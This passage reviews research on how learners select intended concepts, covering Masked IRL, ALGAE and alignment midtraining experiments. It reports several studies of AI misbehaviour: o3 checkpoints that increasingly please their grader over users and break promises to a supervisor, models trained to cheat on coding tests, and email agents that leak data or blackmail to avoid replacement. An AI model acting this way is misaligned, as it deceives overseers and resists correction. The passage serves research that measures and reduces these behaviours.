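A learner may understand strawberries before it understands people. The developer could then fix the concept of a strawberry before the learner is able to learn "whatever the labeller believes" instead. A related proposal from the contest trains a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors and allows only small changes from one reporter to the next. If the first reporter is honest, the later ones might stay honest because switching to human simulation would be a large change.

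The Alignment Research Center gives the counterexample of a predictor that starts to represent the world in an entirely new way. Translating the new representation honestly could require a bigger change than adding a human simulator for it.

Reward training may start too late to teach a language model about the thing labelled before it learns about labelling. *Demand characteristics: a threat model for reward seeking* notes that pretrained models already know about reward models and alignment evaluations. But they also know about many of the things being labelled, such as strawberries, so developers may only need to select a concept the model already has. That could take far fewer labels than teaching the concept from scratch.

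### Values that refer to a person's model of the world

These proposals assume that the intended concept corresponds to something the system can represent. John Wentworth questions this in *The Pointers Problem*. Wentworth models a person as an agent who chooses actions to maximise expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for variables in the person's own model of the world. Most of these variables are latent, meaning the person infers them from what they see and hear, as when they infer someone else's happiness from smiles and words.

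People care about the actual values of these variables. Someone who wants a friend to be happy would not be satisfied by a convincing smile. But people's choices depend only on their estimates of those values. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news of a mass grave, but cannot object to killings that the pictures leave out. From these rankings, the system might learn that the person prefers atrocities to stay out of the news.

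A person's concern for a stranger they will never meet doesn't show in their choices, just as the teacher's fondness for sunshine doesn't. But a powerful AI system, unlike the person, might be able to affect the stranger.

The thing a person values is part of their model of the world and may not match anything real. For example, someone may care whether ghosts are happy. A system that adopts this person's model inherits its mistakes, but a system with a more accurate model may have no variable for what the person values.

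Many concepts probably do have a counterpart. Wentworth gives the example of trees, a pattern so common and useful for prediction that even an alien would have reason to recognise it. Strawberries seem similarly easy, while happiness and fairness may be harder. The pointing argument applies even to the easy concepts, because it concerns which link of the chain the labels select, whereas Wentworth's problem concerns what the first link is. Friedl and colleagues leave out Wentworth's problem by assuming that the agent's model and the true model contain the same variables.

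### Do trained models aim at the task or the grader?

If a grader always rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to do the task and a model that aims to please the grader behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two models by changing what a model believes about its grader. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

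The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the two styles were swapped. If both copies then write in the style they believe the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents must give users the opposite preference because a model told only about the grader might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

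The team applied this to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints more strongly favoured the grader's preferences over those of users and over those of OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

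In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
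|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at nearly the same high rate before reading any documents. The documents therefore mainly made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said the leadership cared more about finishing the task.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that cheated on coding tasks because of how Redwood Research had trained them. For a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

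These results fit the prediction that training on a grader's verdicts can make a model track the grader. But the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes only from the o3 checkpoints, which are unfinished models from a single run. For all the models, most of the tests were short programming tasks. The method also has weaknesses, because the models didn't always recall the documents during a task and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Measured by this method, a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, possibly because the original model already did.

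If the finding holds more widely, the usual remedy for underspecification will not be enough. Adding training levels with the coin elsewhere corrected the agent that went right, because going right no longer earned the reward. But a model that correctly predicts its grader still earns the reward in every new case. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* notes that developers cannot reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. The paper leaves open whether a model pleases its grader as an end in itself or as a means to something else. It considers the first more likely for current models and the second far more worrying, because such a model might stop behaving well once graders had no power over its goals.

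## Stating which aspect is meant and why

A teacher can also tell the learner which aspect matters, and one sentence can replace many examples. In the mug simulation by Hwang and colleagues, a learner would need at least eight comparisons between pairs of paths to identify one of the 242 possible preferences, even with perfect questions and answers. A teacher could instead state the preference directly, for example, "Stay away from the laptop and ignore everything else."

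People seldom give such complete instructions. Most would leave out "ignore everything else", and some would just say "Stay away". Instructions also tend to lack quantities. "Keep the cup upright and stay away from the laptop" names two features, but doesn't specify how much the robot may tilt the cup to gain another ten centimetres of distance. A demonstration can show that trade-off, so instructions and demonstrations can complement each other.

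### Turning an instruction into a mask

Hwang and colleagues' method, Masked IRL, uses instructions to tell the learner what to ignore. Nineteen numbers describe each moment of a path: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, and seven for the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and creates a mask, m, that marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

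A neural network then learns the reward r by minimising

L_IRL + λ L_mask, where L_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|.

L_IRL measures how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations, and λ sets the strength of the second term. The sums run over the recorded states s and their 19 components j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component j. The second term penalises any reward that changes when an irrelevant component changes. In a linear reward with weight w on an irrelevant component, the penalty averages 0.5|w| per state, so training shrinks that weight unless the demonstrations strongly support it.

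Each altered state works like a tie with the original. The program makes these ties by editing the recorded numbers, so it doesn't need to find a real path that differs in only one way.

However, a mask is less precise than an aspect. The mask for "Stay away from the laptop" has to keep the gripper's position, including its height. If the table is always at the same height, the network could still learn to reward carrying the cup low, and only the demonstrations can rule that out.

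Hwang and colleagues compared Masked IRL with an earlier method that gives the network the instruction but no mask. They measured how often each learned reward picked the better of two new paths. Masked IRL was up to 15% more successful, and the earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's, probably because the network permanently lost information that GPT-4o had wrongly marked as irrelevant. With a penalty, the demonstrations can partly correct such a mistake.

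Masked IRL also outperformed the earlier method on a real robot arm, for which two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. On preferences outside the training set, the gap between the chosen path and the best available path was 44.8% smaller with Masked IRL than with the earlier method, and 59.4% smaller when the masks were perfect.

### When the instruction is ambiguous too

The instruction "Stay away" doesn't name an object, and a path that curves around a laptop may have several explanations. Together, the instruction and the path suggest that the person wants to protect the laptop. Hwang and colleagues give another language model, GPT-5, the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 then rewrites the instruction to explain why the demonstration differs from the shortest path. If several readings are possible, it returns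 all of them, and each becomes a training example.

The researchers tested this on six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. A program shortened each instruction by removing either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's answers included the right meaning 76.4% of the time, with an average of 1.12 answers per case. Guessing would be right a third of the time when the object was missing and half the time when the relation was, so the demonstrations helped a lot.

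The table shows how the wording affected GPT-4o's masks. Precision is the share of the numbers it marked as relevant that were in fact relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant numbers that it marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Clarification mainly removed irrelevant numbers from the masks, but it also removed a few relevant ones. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher success rate than the earlier method with ambiguous instructions. This may overstate the benefit, because the researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate round. Only one feature mattered in each case, and instructions that people shorten themselves may be harder to interpret than those the program shortened.

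### Naming a feature the robot lacks

Masked IRL starts from a description of the scene that already contains everything relevant. A robot with a short list of features may lack the one that the teacher has in mind. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, have a language model name it. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. Find the best path under the current reward.
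2. Show GPT-4o this path beside the teacher's demonstration, and ask which single feature best explains why the demonstration is better.
3. Have GPT-4o write code that computes the feature, and add it to the list.
4. Learn new weights from the demonstrations, and stop if the robot's path is now close enough to the teacher's.

Suppose the robot's list of features contains only the distance to its destination, so it carries the coffee straight over the laptop. The contrast with a demonstration that goes around the laptop suggests the missing feature without the teacher having to put it into words.

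The table gives results for a simulated arm after the researchers moved the relevant object. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 means the worst.

| Method | Laptop distance | Height above table | Uprightness | Distance from person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o lists all features at once | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o also sets the weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
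| Learning from raw positions | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random path | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The contrast helped greatly with the laptop but hardly at all with the person. Without it, GPT-4o tended to propose many irrelevant features. Learning from raw positions was about as bad as choosing at random in most cases, which shows that a few demonstrations provide little information by themselves.

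In these simulations, the program determined when to stop by comparing the two paths on the true features, which a real robot would not have access to. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could make this judgement instead. They also acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's priors match what the person wants. If somebody steers around an apple for sentimental reasons, GPT-4o will probably produce a more ordinary explanation.

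People can attach reasons to preference labels too. *PREDILECT* (2024) lets them add a comment, which a language model uses to highlight what mattered in the trajectory. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses the stated reason to separate the part of a trajectory's representation that explains the preference from the rest. The learned reward then depended less on spurious features, though only in simulated tasks.

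### Reasons given before the examples

A developer can also explain the examples before the model sees them. Midtraining is an extra stage between a language model's pretraining and its fine-tuning on examples of good answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use this stage to train a model on artificial documents about its Model Spec, the developer's description of how the model should behave and why.

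Their simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The assistant might value affordable things, or American things, or might just like those cheeses. The researchers wrote a specification for each of the first two explanations and generated documents about it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on the documents about affordability and another on the documents about American things, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

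The two copies generalised differently. The first consistently preferred cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed the intended values less strongly than copies trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations.

The cheese conversations are equally likely under either value, so they can't change the odds between the two. The documents can change those odds in advance by influencing the model's inductive bias, which would otherwise determine the choice.

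Li and colleagues then tested a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The specification included an explanation of how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were conversations with one question and one answer, quite unlike the test. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

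| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents greatly improved the older model's results. For Qwen3, most of the improvement came from the examples, and the documents halved the remaining shortfall. For both models, documents followed by examples without written reasoning also worked better than examples with reasoning but no documents.

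*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) retested the released models and got similar figures: 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 after both stages.

### More rules, more reasons or more examples

Adding reasons to a specification makes it longer, so an improvement might come from the added detail rather than the reasons. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, one added the values behind them, and one added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training data.

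Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. Reasons had a clearer advantage in reducing how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the basic rules, 12% with more rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The experiment supports giving reasons, but it doesn't show that they can replace detailed rules.

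More examples can also make up for missing reasons. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents the same. With documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the examples had no written reasoning, and 10 times fewer if they did. But with the largest sets of examples with reasoning, Qwen3 almost never misbehaved with or without documents, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. Each condition also had only one training run.

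Written reasoning in the examples may work for much the same reason as the documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases in which an assistant declines an opportunity to do something unethical. Harmful behaviour in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with instructions encouraging the model to consider matters such as honesty and human authority, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still always declined, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on these answers reduced harmful behaviour to about 3%.

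Stating a reason for a refusal rules out some other explanations, such as the assistant being too busy to notice the opportunity. The instructions may have improved the answers in other ways too, so the reasons may account for only part of the improvement.

### Why other tests found less

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported mostly negative results. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on as many about systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar questions, without any safety training.

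On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In five of seven chat evaluations, the first two behaved about equally well. In another, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better. In agentic tests, the three copies' averages were statistically indistinguishable. Further reinforcement learning usually affected chat behaviour more than the documents did.

Google DeepMind researchers had more success with Gemini 3 Flash. They trained it on documents about a Gemini with certain good traits, then on conversations that showed those traits. In one of four tests, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to endorse delusions. The other three used office tools, strong performance incentives, or an auditor who increased the pressure over five turns. The conversations improved behaviour in all four. The documents improved it in most, and often added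 to the effect of the conversations.

The table compares these experiments with those on Qwen and Claude.

| Study | Documents about | Examples of the intended behaviour | Later reinforcement learning | Effect of documents in unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A specification and its reasons | Yes | None | Large |
| OpenAI | Fictional AI systems facing a choice | No | Mathematics, programming and questions | No consistent benefit |
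| Google DeepMind | The model's own traits | Yes | None reported | Benefit in most tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about good AI systems | In some versions | Tasks that reward harmless behaviour | Benefit that lasted |

The most important difference, shown in the third column, is probably that Li and colleagues' documents explained examples the model would see later. OpenAI's model never saw such examples, so the documents had no ambiguity to resolve. OpenAI's result is some evidence that documents alone can't give a model lasting values, but we can learn little from it about whether reasons can guide learning from ambiguous examples. Li and colleagues also found that documents without examples did much less to prevent harmful behaviour.

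Later training could also explain some of the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers regardless of the model's values.

The documents also differed in content, but OpenAI's did explain why the AI system rejected the other action. Such documents also do not seem to need to be about the model itself. Kutasov and colleagues reduced harmful behaviour with stories about AI systems in general, and combining these with documents about Claude's constitution lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

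The choice of tests also matters, because an average over many unrelated tests can hide an effect confined to a few. On OpenAI's blackmail test, which came from the same earlier research as Li and colleagues' email scenarios, the copy trained on good behaviour did better than the copy trained on bad behaviour.

Some negative results may be due to poor documents. The Google DeepMind team spent many weeks on midtraining without success, and often damaged the model's other abilities. The document about traits that eventually worked best also explained how to balance the traits and when not to follow them, but the team did not test the effect of these explanations separately. OpenAI also cautions that it tried only one kind of document, and perhaps too few documents.

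Documents can also provide more tokens to learn from. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a model trained on whole documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, while a model trained on questions and answers learned from 0.19 million, because standard chat training uses only the answers. A better result from documents in such a comparison would not show that the format caused it.

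### Does a reason select an aspect or supply one?

In the cheese experiment, the documents could make a model pro-American through aspect selection, by leading it to interpret the cheese preferences as a sign of pro-American values. They could also make it pro-American regardless of the cheese, which would not be aspect selection.

Baines and colleagues measure the difference with four versions of a model:

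interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is how often the model expresses the value in question. Suppose this is 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with cheese only, and 60% with documents only. If it is 65% with both, the interaction is 65 − 45 − 60 + 40 = 0, so the combined effect is just the sum of the separate effects. If it is 80% with both, the interaction is 15 percentage points, which suggests that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese.

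Repeating the experiment on six models with both values gave twelve interactions. Six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the interaction was 16 points for pro-American values but absent for affordability. In Mistral's Nemo, it was 20 points for affordability and almost zero for pro-American values. Three models were more pro-American after the documents alone than after the documents and the cheese.

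Giving a reason sometimes determines which aspect a model attends to, but some of the effect comes from documents teaching the value directly. The replication had only one training run per condition, and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring, so it doesn't establish how large the effect usually is.

A language model already has concepts of affordability and American culture. To test reasons that depend on unfamiliar ideas, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The models then learned from 8,192 assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

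When the charter and profit later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, followed the charter 90% of the time after reading documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after reading documents about profit. The documents gave the model a new aspect to attend to, and ambiguous examples were enough to get it to act on that aspect.

But the models struggled with parts of the charter that the examples never showed. In a separate test, the assignments clearly followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. The documents raised GLM's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and the smaller Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions.

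Examples can even weaken the rules they leave out. The researchers also invented "Python 4", a programming language with eight unusual rules, and described all eight in documents. They then fine-tuned GLM on 1,024 examples, most of which were programs that used only four of the rules. The model's use of those four rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. It may have learned that Python 4 differs from ordinary Python only in the ways the examples show.

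The Google DeepMind team ran into a related problem when they trained Gemini to ask for clarification of vague questions. All their examples showed a vague question followed by a request for clarification, and the model then asked for clarification even about "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but without clear questions for contrast, the examples fitted "always ask" as well as "ask when the question is vague".

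### When the reason and the examples conflict

In the dispatcher experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous assignments, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The model that had read about the charter followed it 13% of the time, down from 90%. The model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

They consider this surprising because the documents contained vastly more text than the contrary examples, but an ideal learner would change its mind even faster. Suppose the documents leave it 90% confident in the charter. The 8,028 ambiguous assignments are equally likely under both motives, so they don't affect that figure. If a contrary assignment is 19 times as likely from a dispatcher who cares about profit, two of them reduce the learner's confidence in the charter to about 2%. All 164 informative examples pointed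 to profit. Mixing a few randomly placed coins into CoinRun's training levels worked for the same reason.

The contrary examples also made the model more sensitive to price. Before them, it followed the charter at about the same rate no matter how much more the charter's choice cost. Afterwards, it followed the charter much less often as the extra cost rose.

A developer may not want the examples to override the documents so easily, because a few examples could be mistakes. Documents offer some protection when most of the other examples support the stated reason. In a replication of the email test with Qwen2.5, Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good answers with bad ones. With 2% bad answers, a model given the documents behaved harmfully 31% of the time, compared with 65% for one without them. With 20% bad answers, the rate with documents reached 67%, about the same as before any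 training. Li and colleagues had reported less sensitivity to bad answers, but their model in that comparison misbehaved about half the time even without bad answers, so it had less room to get worse.

The training method also affects whether a stated reason still influences the model after training. Baines and colleagues gave Gemma 4 the charter documents and then trained it on the ambiguous assignments in two ways. The documents raised its use of the charter by 34 percentage points when it learned by copying correct assignments, but by only 8 when it learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models that could reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

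A stated reason should not always override the demonstrations, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. In PRISM, for example, participants' accounts of what had influenced them had little connection with measurable features of the answers. Masked IRL allows a compromise, since λ determines how strong the evidence from demonstrations must be to override the mask. Midtraining has no such setting, although the developer can change the proportions of documents and examples.

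Asking the model about its values may not reveal whether the charter or the contrary examples now determine its behavior. After training on the 2% of contrary examples, the model previously trained on text about the charter could still describe it, and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before. The Google DeepMind team found that early versions of their model could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of Claude's constitution were less likely to blackmail, but their comparison did not include training examples that contradicted the constitution.
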